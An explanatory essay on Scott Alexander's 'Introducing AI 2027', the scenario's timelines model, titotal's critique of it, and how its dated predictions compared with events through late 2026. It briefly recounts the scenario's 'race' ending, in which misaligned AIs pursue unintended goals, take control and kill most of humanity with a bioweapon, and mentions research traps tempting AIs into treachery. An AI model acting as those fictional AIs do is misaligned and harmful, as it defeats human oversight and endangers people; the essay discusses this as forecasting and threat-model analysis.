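# Scott Alexander's "Introducing AI 2027" and how the scenario's predictions fared

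## How the scenario was written and what the post claimed

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story that starts in mid-2025 and runs to about 2030. Its central idea is that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, they speed up the development of their successors. In the story, the best AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people at every intellectual task in only about a year. Forecasters call this kind of runaway progress an intelligence explosion, or takeoff. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is one of the scenario's five named authors, presented it to his readers in a short post, *Introducing AI 2027*.

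### Authors and method

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project. He worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, and he risked losing millions of dollars in stock by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage the company. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, made the forecasts of computing power and security.

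Alexander joined in October 2024 as a part-time volunteer for writing and publicity. He says the first thing he read was a giant spreadsheet. In the post, he takes no credit for the forecast or for most of the writing. Lifland gave him more credit in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Daniel Filan. He said Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts, including the final one, and probably contributed a great deal to its success.

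The work began long before Alexander joined. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the team had no particular ending in mind. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then what they thought would follow from it, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the whole draft and repeated the process.

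Working forwards exposes gaps in the reasoning, because each step has to follow from the one before. But a long chain of plausible steps is improbable as a whole. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before, have about an 11% chance of all being right. The authors also couldn't simply pick the most likely event for every month. Lifland gave Filan the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include such an event, though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. So the authors tried to choose the most likely course for the large matters (timing, government involvement, whether the AIs share human goals) and filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs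 develop in the story.

In the first ending, called "race," the leading company finds signs that its AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals other than the ones their makers intended, but it presses on after a shallow fix. By 2030 the AIs run nearly everything, and they kill almost all of humanity with a bioweapon. The authors then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises, in which the company goes back to an earlier, safer model and loses a few months. Lifland said they added it mainly because they wanted to see what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which solving the problem took much longer than two or three months, but gave up because they could not make the international politics believable.

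The team used a tabletop war game to inform its drafts. The exercise lasts four hours with 8 to 14 players and opens in April 2027, when an American company has just automated its programming and China has stolen a copy of the system. The team chose that date because it is "the last time period in our scenario" that feels anything like a robust prediction. On the scenario's front page, the authors report about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, while on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page they report more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers.

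The research supplements that accompany the story were written at different stages. Dean's computing forecasts came early, and the team used them directly in the text. Lifland did the timelines and takeoff forecasts late. He told Filan that they helped space the milestones within 2027 but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning, since moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting. The choice of 2027 therefore roughly reflected Kokotajlo's own estimate when drafting began, rather than the output of the published timelines model.

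### The story and its dates

In Alexander's summary, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. In the resulting intelligence explosion, AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

In early 2027 the US government recognises the technology's importance, possibly because of its value in cyberwarfare, and makes the AI companies something like defence contractors, without nationalising them. At about the same time, China steals the weights of the leading American model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone with a copy can run it. The two countries are then nearly level, and they enter an arms race in which both cut corners on safety. By about 2029 machines do most of the work in the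 economy. Misaligned AIs could move against humans as early as 2030. If the AIs are aligned, Alexander expects power to go by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, which he calls "technofeudalism". Space colonisation begins around the end of the decade.

The superhuman coder is the milestone that starts all this. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as a system that lets a company, using 5% of its computing power, run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would be running 6,000 agents. The agents need only carry out experiments, and people may still decide which ones are worth doing. In the scenario, the leading company has superhuman coders by April 2027.

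To judge how far off that was, the forecasters used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

Coding uplift and AI-driven acceleration are easy to confuse. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. AI-driven acceleration is how many times faster AI progress as a whole runs because AI helps with the research. It is much smaller than coding uplift because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and because part of the progress comes from buying more chips. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that a 50% gain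 in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) 15% faster. Jurkovic assumes that algorithms accounted for half of all AI progress in 2024. By this rough calculation, people working 1.5 times as fast would speed up AI progress as a whole by only 7 or 8%. The scenario's "progress multiplier", which is 1.5 in early 2026, falls between the two measures because it covers only algorithmic progress.

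### "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated"

Alexander explains the post's subtitle near the end. While the team was writing, lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion, the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of happening, slipped from 2027 to 2028. Lifland later compiled the dates in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had been 2027 since December 2022, and he pushed it back in February 2025, two months before publication. He mainly credited an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the timelines supplement. Alexander says the story kept its original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one, and because "it would be annoying to change".

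A forecast's median and mode differ when it has a long tail of late dates. The table shows how two invented forecasters divide 100% of their probability among the years when a milestone could arrive.

| Year | Forecaster A | A, running total | Forecaster B | B, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% | 6% | 7% |
| 2027 | 22% | 37% | 13% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 54% | 12% | 32% |
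| 2029 | 11% | 65% | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 73% | 9% | 51% |
| Later, spread thinly | 27% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

2027 is the most likely year in both A and B. A's median is 2028, the year its cumulative probability passes 50%, while B's is the end of 2030. The medians are later than 2027 because arrival can't come much earlier than the present but could come decades later, and that later probability is spread over many years, none of them more likely than 2027.

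Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, and the combined forecast of three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033. Lifland's median for general intelligence was 2031.

Alexander took the forecast seriously but did not quite share it. His own median was also later than Kokotajlo's, and he suggests that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the ways things might go. Forecaster B, who put 20% on arrival by the end of 2027, would agree. Alexander gave the same figure in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, where he told Dwarkesh Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving so fast. In the same conversation he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's 70%.

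The post's hedge is hard to miss. Readers who went straight to the scenario would have had a different impression, because it is titled "AI 2027" and the authors call it "our best guess." They added a paragraph on modes and medians to the front page only in November 2025. Going by the April 2025 numbers, though, most of the team would not be surprised if 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion.

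### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Alexander opens the post with Kokotajlo's track record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a history of the next five years. He used the same method as in AI 2027, writing 2022 first, then taking it as given and writing 2023, and so on. "He got it all right," Alexander writes, then qualifies this to "not literally all" and lists three errors. Kokotajlo predicted a chip battle in 2024, but the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. He predicted that AI would reach human level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda, which did not come. When Alexander praised the essay on Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo told him that he was overdoing it.

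The essay's best predictions were very good. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, that developers would then have models write "notes to self" before answering (now called chain of thought), and that they would later build teams of cooperating agents. He predicted that by 2023, revenue would cover training costs within about a year. He estimated that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations; xAI's Grok-2, from that year, used roughly 3×10²⁵. He also correctly predicted that in 2025 safety researchers would build traps to tempt AIs into treachery and then argue over confusing results.

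Kokotajlo made other wrong predictions besides the three Alexander named. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, and the excitement about chatbots to fade that year as growth slowed. He predicted that by 2026 the internet would split into separate ideological territories, including a Christian network built by Mormons. He also expected agents to come out of training on video games, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He conceded the points about propaganda, factories and games in an interview with Collier for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

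In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), one reader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them. The yearly rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong, though the page's printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low. Accuracy was lower for later years, with 7 of 9 predictions fully right for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, which had five of the seven errors. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the grading took about an hour and was done largely by intuition, and Lifland commented on the scores. But the grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. Nardo, with two more years of events to go on, reached the same view in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), finding that the technical forecasts held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones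 mostly did not.

Kokotajlo's earlier essay is decent evidence that he can see where the technology is going a few years ahead. It is much weaker evidence for the theft of weights, the bargain between Washington and the companies, or the arms race, which decide how the story in *AI 2027* ends. Kokotajlo told Collier that he expects the new scenario to be harder to get right than the essay because it looks fewer years ahead but covers much more technological change, including several more transitions and the intelligence explosion itself.

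## The timelines model and titotal's critique of it

The case for 2027 depends on how soon a superhuman coder could arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated this with two simulation models. They gave a range for each uncertain input. A program then drew a random value from each range, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times.

### How the model worked

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues the trend METR had found in time horizons, which doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 and about every 3.5 months from 2024. The faster figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and asked when the horizon, then 15 minutes, would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

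They disagreed about what "long enough" meant. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects could automate large coding projects. But he set his estimate higher because METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were competent rather than outstanding and often didn't know the code they were working on. The forecasters then added about four months for making such an AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

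Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. The forecasters first estimated when an AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. That score is roughly what the best human could manage with eight hours per task; Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. They then listed the gaps that would remain between an AI scoring 1.5 and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives their central estimates.

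| Gap remaining after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

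Lifland's figures add up to about three and a half years, Jurkovic's to less than three, and FutureSearch's to more than six. These sums are rough because the underlying ranges are wide and lopsided. Lifland's range for working without tests, for example, was 0.8 to 45 months. The FutureSearch forecasters worried most about feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts, but real projects rarely have a score to check.

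Both methods also made assumptions about the shape of the trend and about how much AI speeds up research. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long; 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before; and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Algorithmic progress starts out about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, it is 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's estimate and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. Because this speedup applies to every run, even the "exponential" runs accelerate in calendar time.

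These were the resulting medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% ranges for the simulations:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | Aug 2027 (Oct 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | Dec 2028 (Dec 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
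| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | Feb 2029 (Apr 2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | Mar 2030 (Feb 2026 to 2095) | none | none |

Lifland's personal median of 2030 was later than the median from either of his April simulations, because he expected the factors they left out to cause delay on balance. FutureSearch's forecasters added about a year for similar reasons. Their *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027: Not So Fast* mentions government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the chance that AI companies stumble or have other priorities.

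The May figures come from a revision that Lifland made after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon method's forecast and 8 months to the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast. Lifland also made superexponential growth more likely to begin as time horizons lengthened. Only a quarter of the revised time-horizon runs had it from the start.

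### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

The superexponential curve has a peculiar property, and much of the later argument was about it. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less. Then n doublings take

D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹D = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10D. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 10D months, and the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. With the model's central value of 4.5 months for D, this takes 45 months, even without counting any speedup of research by AI.

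An AI that starts at 15 minutes needs 9.4 doublings to reach a target of 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work. Those doublings take about 28 months on the superexponential curve and 42 under plain exponential growth. An AI that starts 60 times lower, at 15 seconds, needs 15.3 doublings, which take about 36 months on the superexponential curve and 69 under exponential growth. The lower start adds 27 months in the exponential case but only 8 in the superexponential one, because the extra doublings come at the end, when doublings are quick.

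The required time horizon matters just as little. Lifland's requirement of ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half, but it adds only about 8 months on the superexponential curve. The result depends much more on D and on the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each took 15% less. The April model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

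### The objections and the replies

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, calling both the structure and the evidence weak. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They rejected most of the criticisms but conceded several errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They still held that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 had been a serious possibility.

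titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, which had almost half the probability and, in titotal's view, very little behind it. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the faster doublings since 2024. But those could be a one-off gain from training AIs to act as agents, or the start of a new and steady pace. They had also argued that, for people, one-month and two-month tasks differ less in difficulty than one-day and two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this carries over to AIs, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects. Another argument, in a footnote, pointed the wrong way. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this favoured superexponential growth. If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from the earlier releases, and real progress was slower than it looked. The authors withdrew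 the argument.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their reasoning for a superexponential curve had been underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for it, but said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Lifland told Filan in 2026 that he now gives it about 90%. His main argument is that the time horizon compares AIs with people, so an AI that beats people at coding projects of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also argues that long projects depend mostly on general skills that carry over between projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

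The argument from infinity is good if such an AI is possible, but it does not establish when the curve starts to bend, which the forecast depends on. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration begins somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. He once estimated how hard various steps would be without looking at what the answers implied for the model. The estimates implied a cut of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. By his own estimates, the 10% curve was too fast at the short horizons where the simulation began. He also told Filan that if he is right, AIs' success rates should fall off less steeply as tasks get longer, but that this was perhaps not happening yet.

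titotal also objected to the arithmetic above. A reader had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still put the most likely arrival of superhuman coders in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that nobody should lower the starting horizon without adjusting the other parameters. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a less capable AI should have a longer doubling time. In the worked example, an AI with a 15-second horizon on the same curve would need 8.4 months for its next doubling, not 4.5, and would take about 67 months to reach the target instead of 36. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond case, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on two numbers that the data barely constrain.

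titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it would have described the past. It did badly. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, though Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. Far enough back, it even implied that AI had been slowing researchers down. The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to grow the *extra* speed from AI, from 0.1 to 7.5, and add it to the human pace of 1. The code instead grew the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, algorithmic progress should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but in the simulation it was 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this alone moved the time-horizon median 9 months later.

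The corrected superexponential curve fits METR's past measurements much better, while the exponential curve fits the earliest measurements worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo call the good fit lucky because they had not tested it before publishing. They also give less weight to the oldest models, which METR measured on a different set of tasks.

Some of the criticism concerned differences between the code and its description. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which projected a score of 1.5 sometime in 2026. The simulation didn't use that result, but instead used a range of dates that each forecaster entered. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first wrote that the supplement had left out these ranges, then withdrew the charge because it had included them. The authors said that the fit had informed their judgement and denied misrepresenting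 anything, but they clarified the text. They also accepted that they had joined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts of the model poorly.

The public graph was a plainer mistake. The scenario's website showed a smooth curve of rising time horizons that did not come from the timelines model. Kokotajlo and Alexander later shared it on social media and Alexander's blog with new AI systems marked on it. Lifland had run out of time to extract a real curve from the model, so he drew a simplified one in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%. Months after the critique, the authors found that even this curve was wrong, because the code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so the steps ran from 10 to 100 to 10,000, rather than from 10 to 20 to 40. The resulting curve rose faster during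 2025 than almost any of the model's runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised, but pointed out that the error had worked against them. New models in spring 2025 fell on the published curve and would have fallen above a correct one, which would have looked like better evidence for fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo are right about the direction of the error, but the timelines model had not produced the published curve, so results that matched the curve did not test the model. People who saw the graph had no way of knowing that.

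titotal's last point would hold even for code without bugs. METR had only 11 data points, and many curves go through them. titotal fitted two, each with three adjustable numbers and each accelerating, that match the past about equally well. By 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six such stories put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog. It does mean that anyone who prefers the superexponential curve must defend it with arguments like Lifland's about long projects, since the measurements of early 2025 cannot settle the matter.

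Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the combined effect of all the fixes, including Johnson's and a few of their own. With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The median wait, counted from publication, almost doubled. The core conclusion was modest enough to survive, since a 30% chance is still a serious possibility.

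### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal objected most to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". titotal wrote that a physicist wants a model to have strong theory or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it, and that this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, and advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that would go badly if they were wrong.

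The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, accepted much of the critique. He agreed that the model contained too little uncertainty and that the gaps after RE-Bench were mostly guesswork, and said he would probably take them out of the calculation. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast of human affairs to the standards of physics. People have to make decisions anyway, and the alternative to a rough model is usually a number somebody made up. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the example of law school, which takes years up front and brings its rewards over a career. Anyone who enrols without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that it will not upend legal work soon.

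A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that being unprepared for early AI could be much worse than preparing for it and being wrong. The people known to have acted on the scenario had mostly made moderate changes, such as saving less or putting off having children, and could recover if AI came late. A commenter there objected that a formal model can do more harm than having none. The commenter's examples were the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and an influential paper on government debt that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

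The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that titotal's critique was the review, and that it had worked. One of his readers pointed out that journals review papers before publication, whereas most people who will ever read *AI 2027* had read it before anyone found the bugs.

Like titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo recommend plans that hold up under great uncertainty, adding only that these should allow for AI arriving early. The two sides disagree about how much the simulation adds to the judgement of the people who chose its inputs. The April results suggest that it added little. Jurkovic and FutureSearch used the same benchmarks-and-gaps method but got medians of 2027 and 2032, because they had guessed differently about the gaps. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to what he already believed, but had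 probably done so to some extent. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the supplement, stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

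## The scenario's dated predictions compared with events

*AI 2027* predicts figures and events for every few months from mid-2025 on, so parts of it can be checked even though it is too early to check its date for the arrival of superhuman coders. Its authors graded these predictions in February and August 2026, and several outsiders have also checked them.

### How the authors grade

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses results as a pace of progress, where 1x means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5x means half as fast. For instance, the scenario has a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October 2025, six months after publication, so the pace was two divided by six, or about 0.33x.

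If the pace stays constant, it also gives new dates for the story's later events. In the story, the takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32 and the takeoff would begin in December 2027; at 75%, they become 28 and it would begin in August 2027. Later events slip further, so at 65% the superintelligence that the story has around the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. The authors didn't expect the pace to stay constant, because they thought companies would add computing power and staff more slowly than before. After accounting for that slowdown, they got a takeoff running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

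When a forecast is only a few months old, even a short delay means progress is much slower than predicted. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), a reader checked two of the scenario's benchmark predictions for August. By the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, against a predicted 65%, and 82% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, against a predicted 85%. The reader concluded that progress was behind by "weeks, not months". Commenters replied that taking five months instead of four was already a sizeable slowdown, and that the scores were still short of the predictions. They also disputed the scores. The 82% came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel, and the OSWorld result was for a revised version of the test, on which some older models did better than before and others worse.

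### The February 2026 grading

The authors estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The table shows some of the predictions they checked. Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of year | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
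| First AI company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Largest training run, late 2025 | 10²⁷ operations | probably none larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Leader's head start over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

SWE-bench Verified was the clearest disappointment. The best score was about 72% when the authors made their prediction, and models gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The authors graded themselves strictly, since the October post had listed the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, at 80%.

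METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04x the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, one of those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66x the pace of the curve the authors had shared publicly, but that curve was drawn incorrectly, so only the first comparison tests the model.

The research speed-up from AI, which the story calls the progress multiplier, was also behind schedule. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning of the story. Direct evidence was thin and contradictory. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2x in a survey. Even a 2x coding uplift would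 mean a much smaller speed-up for research as a whole, and the story has the multiplier reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026.

The 65% total depends heavily on how the results are averaged. The authors sorted 15 predictions into categories, averaged within each category, and then averaged the categories. Variations on this method gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than predictions about what AI could do. That is a sensible reason, but the choice of method can move the start of the takeoff from May 2027, at a pace of 84%, to April 2028, at 58%.

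The authors thought most of the story's descriptive claims were on pace. Personal-assistant agents appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users, while coding agents caught on quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official risk levels for biological weapons, in line with the story's warning that AI could help terrorists. Some of these predictions were easy. The authors admit that companies were already training models to follow a written specification, as the story describes, when they published it. They also noted that the story may have been wrong to include no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, since xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, partly because of what users had asked it.

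### The August 2026 regrading

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and used 75% as a working figure.

The rise from 65% is hard to interpret because the authors changed what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also began to grade the research speed-up from companies' internal models separately from the speed-up from public models. But part of the improvement was real. Revenue exceeded the scenario's predictions by more than before. Valuations had been far behind in February, but by spring OpenAI and Anthropic were each valued at around $1 trillion in private trading, the scenario's figure for April 2026.

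The authors were most pleased with the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation". In it, the leading company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI, and the public gets a model that resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had already written in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that coding agents were improving faster than they expected.

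The predictions in the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", were much less accurate. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, pools its companies' work, and sends over 80% of its new AI chips to a site beside the country's largest nuclear power plant. Kokotajlo and colleagues saw no sign of this by August, though they noted that they are not China experts. They still thought the chapter's estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI computing power was reasonable. They also called its six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models basically right, though the gap was about four months on one index of model ability.

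The scenario also overestimated security. By mid-2026 its leading company has reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, which means it can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The authors concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though the companies may protect their model weights better than the rest of their systems. Weaker security makes an American model easier to steal, but without the national push the scenario predicted, China would have less use for it.

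The authors called public salience, the attention that ordinary people pay to AI, their biggest error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress, but they felt that people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier and wondered if they had picked a poor measure. A reader replied that their impression came from the kind of people they talk to, and that the survey was the better guide. In the same discussion, one of the authors suggested leaving salience out of the pace because public inattention doesn't slow AI progress, a change that would have raised the total.

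### The predictions for late 2026

The table compares several of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 with figures from the autumn. The predicted time horizon comes from the timelines model's central path, and the other predictions come from the story.

| Prediction for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | $81 billion (31 October) |
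| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.75 trillion (19 November) |
| 80% time horizon | about three working weeks | on course for about six hours |
| Rise in the stock market during 2026 | 30% | about 11% (mid-November) |

Anthropic is now the leading company by revenue. Its October figure comes from its filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reported that the company had already passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic therefore took at most 16 months to reach a level that takes about 21 months in the story, which is at least 1.3 times as fast. The filing includes a warning that growth could slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

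Anthropic's valuation is closer to the scenario's prediction than it was, but still below it. The company sold its first public shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It was briefly worth more than $2 trillion during the day (Bonifacic, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*, 2026). A smooth rise from the story's $1 trillion in April to its $2.5 trillion in December would pass $1.75 trillion around September, so the valuation is now rising at roughly 0.9x the predicted pace. Customers are spending more on AI than predicted, but investors value Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised revenue, compared with about 45 times for the story's company.

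The time horizon has fallen much further behind. In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached an 80% time horizon of three hours in April, and that Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. The predicted three working weeks is 120 hours, 20 times Todd's forecast. Starting from 15 minutes, reaching 120 hours would have taken almost nine doublings, while reaching six hours takes between four and five. The gap is larger than February's score of 1.04x would suggest because the model's path steepens as it approaches the superhuman coder, so being a few months late in 2026 leaves AI many more hours short than it did in 2025. The authors had also warned that long time horizons would be hard to measure.

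The S&P 500 rose from about 6,850 at the end of 2025 to about 7,630 in mid-November, much less than the predicted 30% gain. In the scenario, by late 2026 AI is taking some jobs and creating others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. Todd found no large effect on overall employment. That fits the scenario, in which most of the economic upheaval comes later, but a national average can't show whether junior programmers are in trouble.

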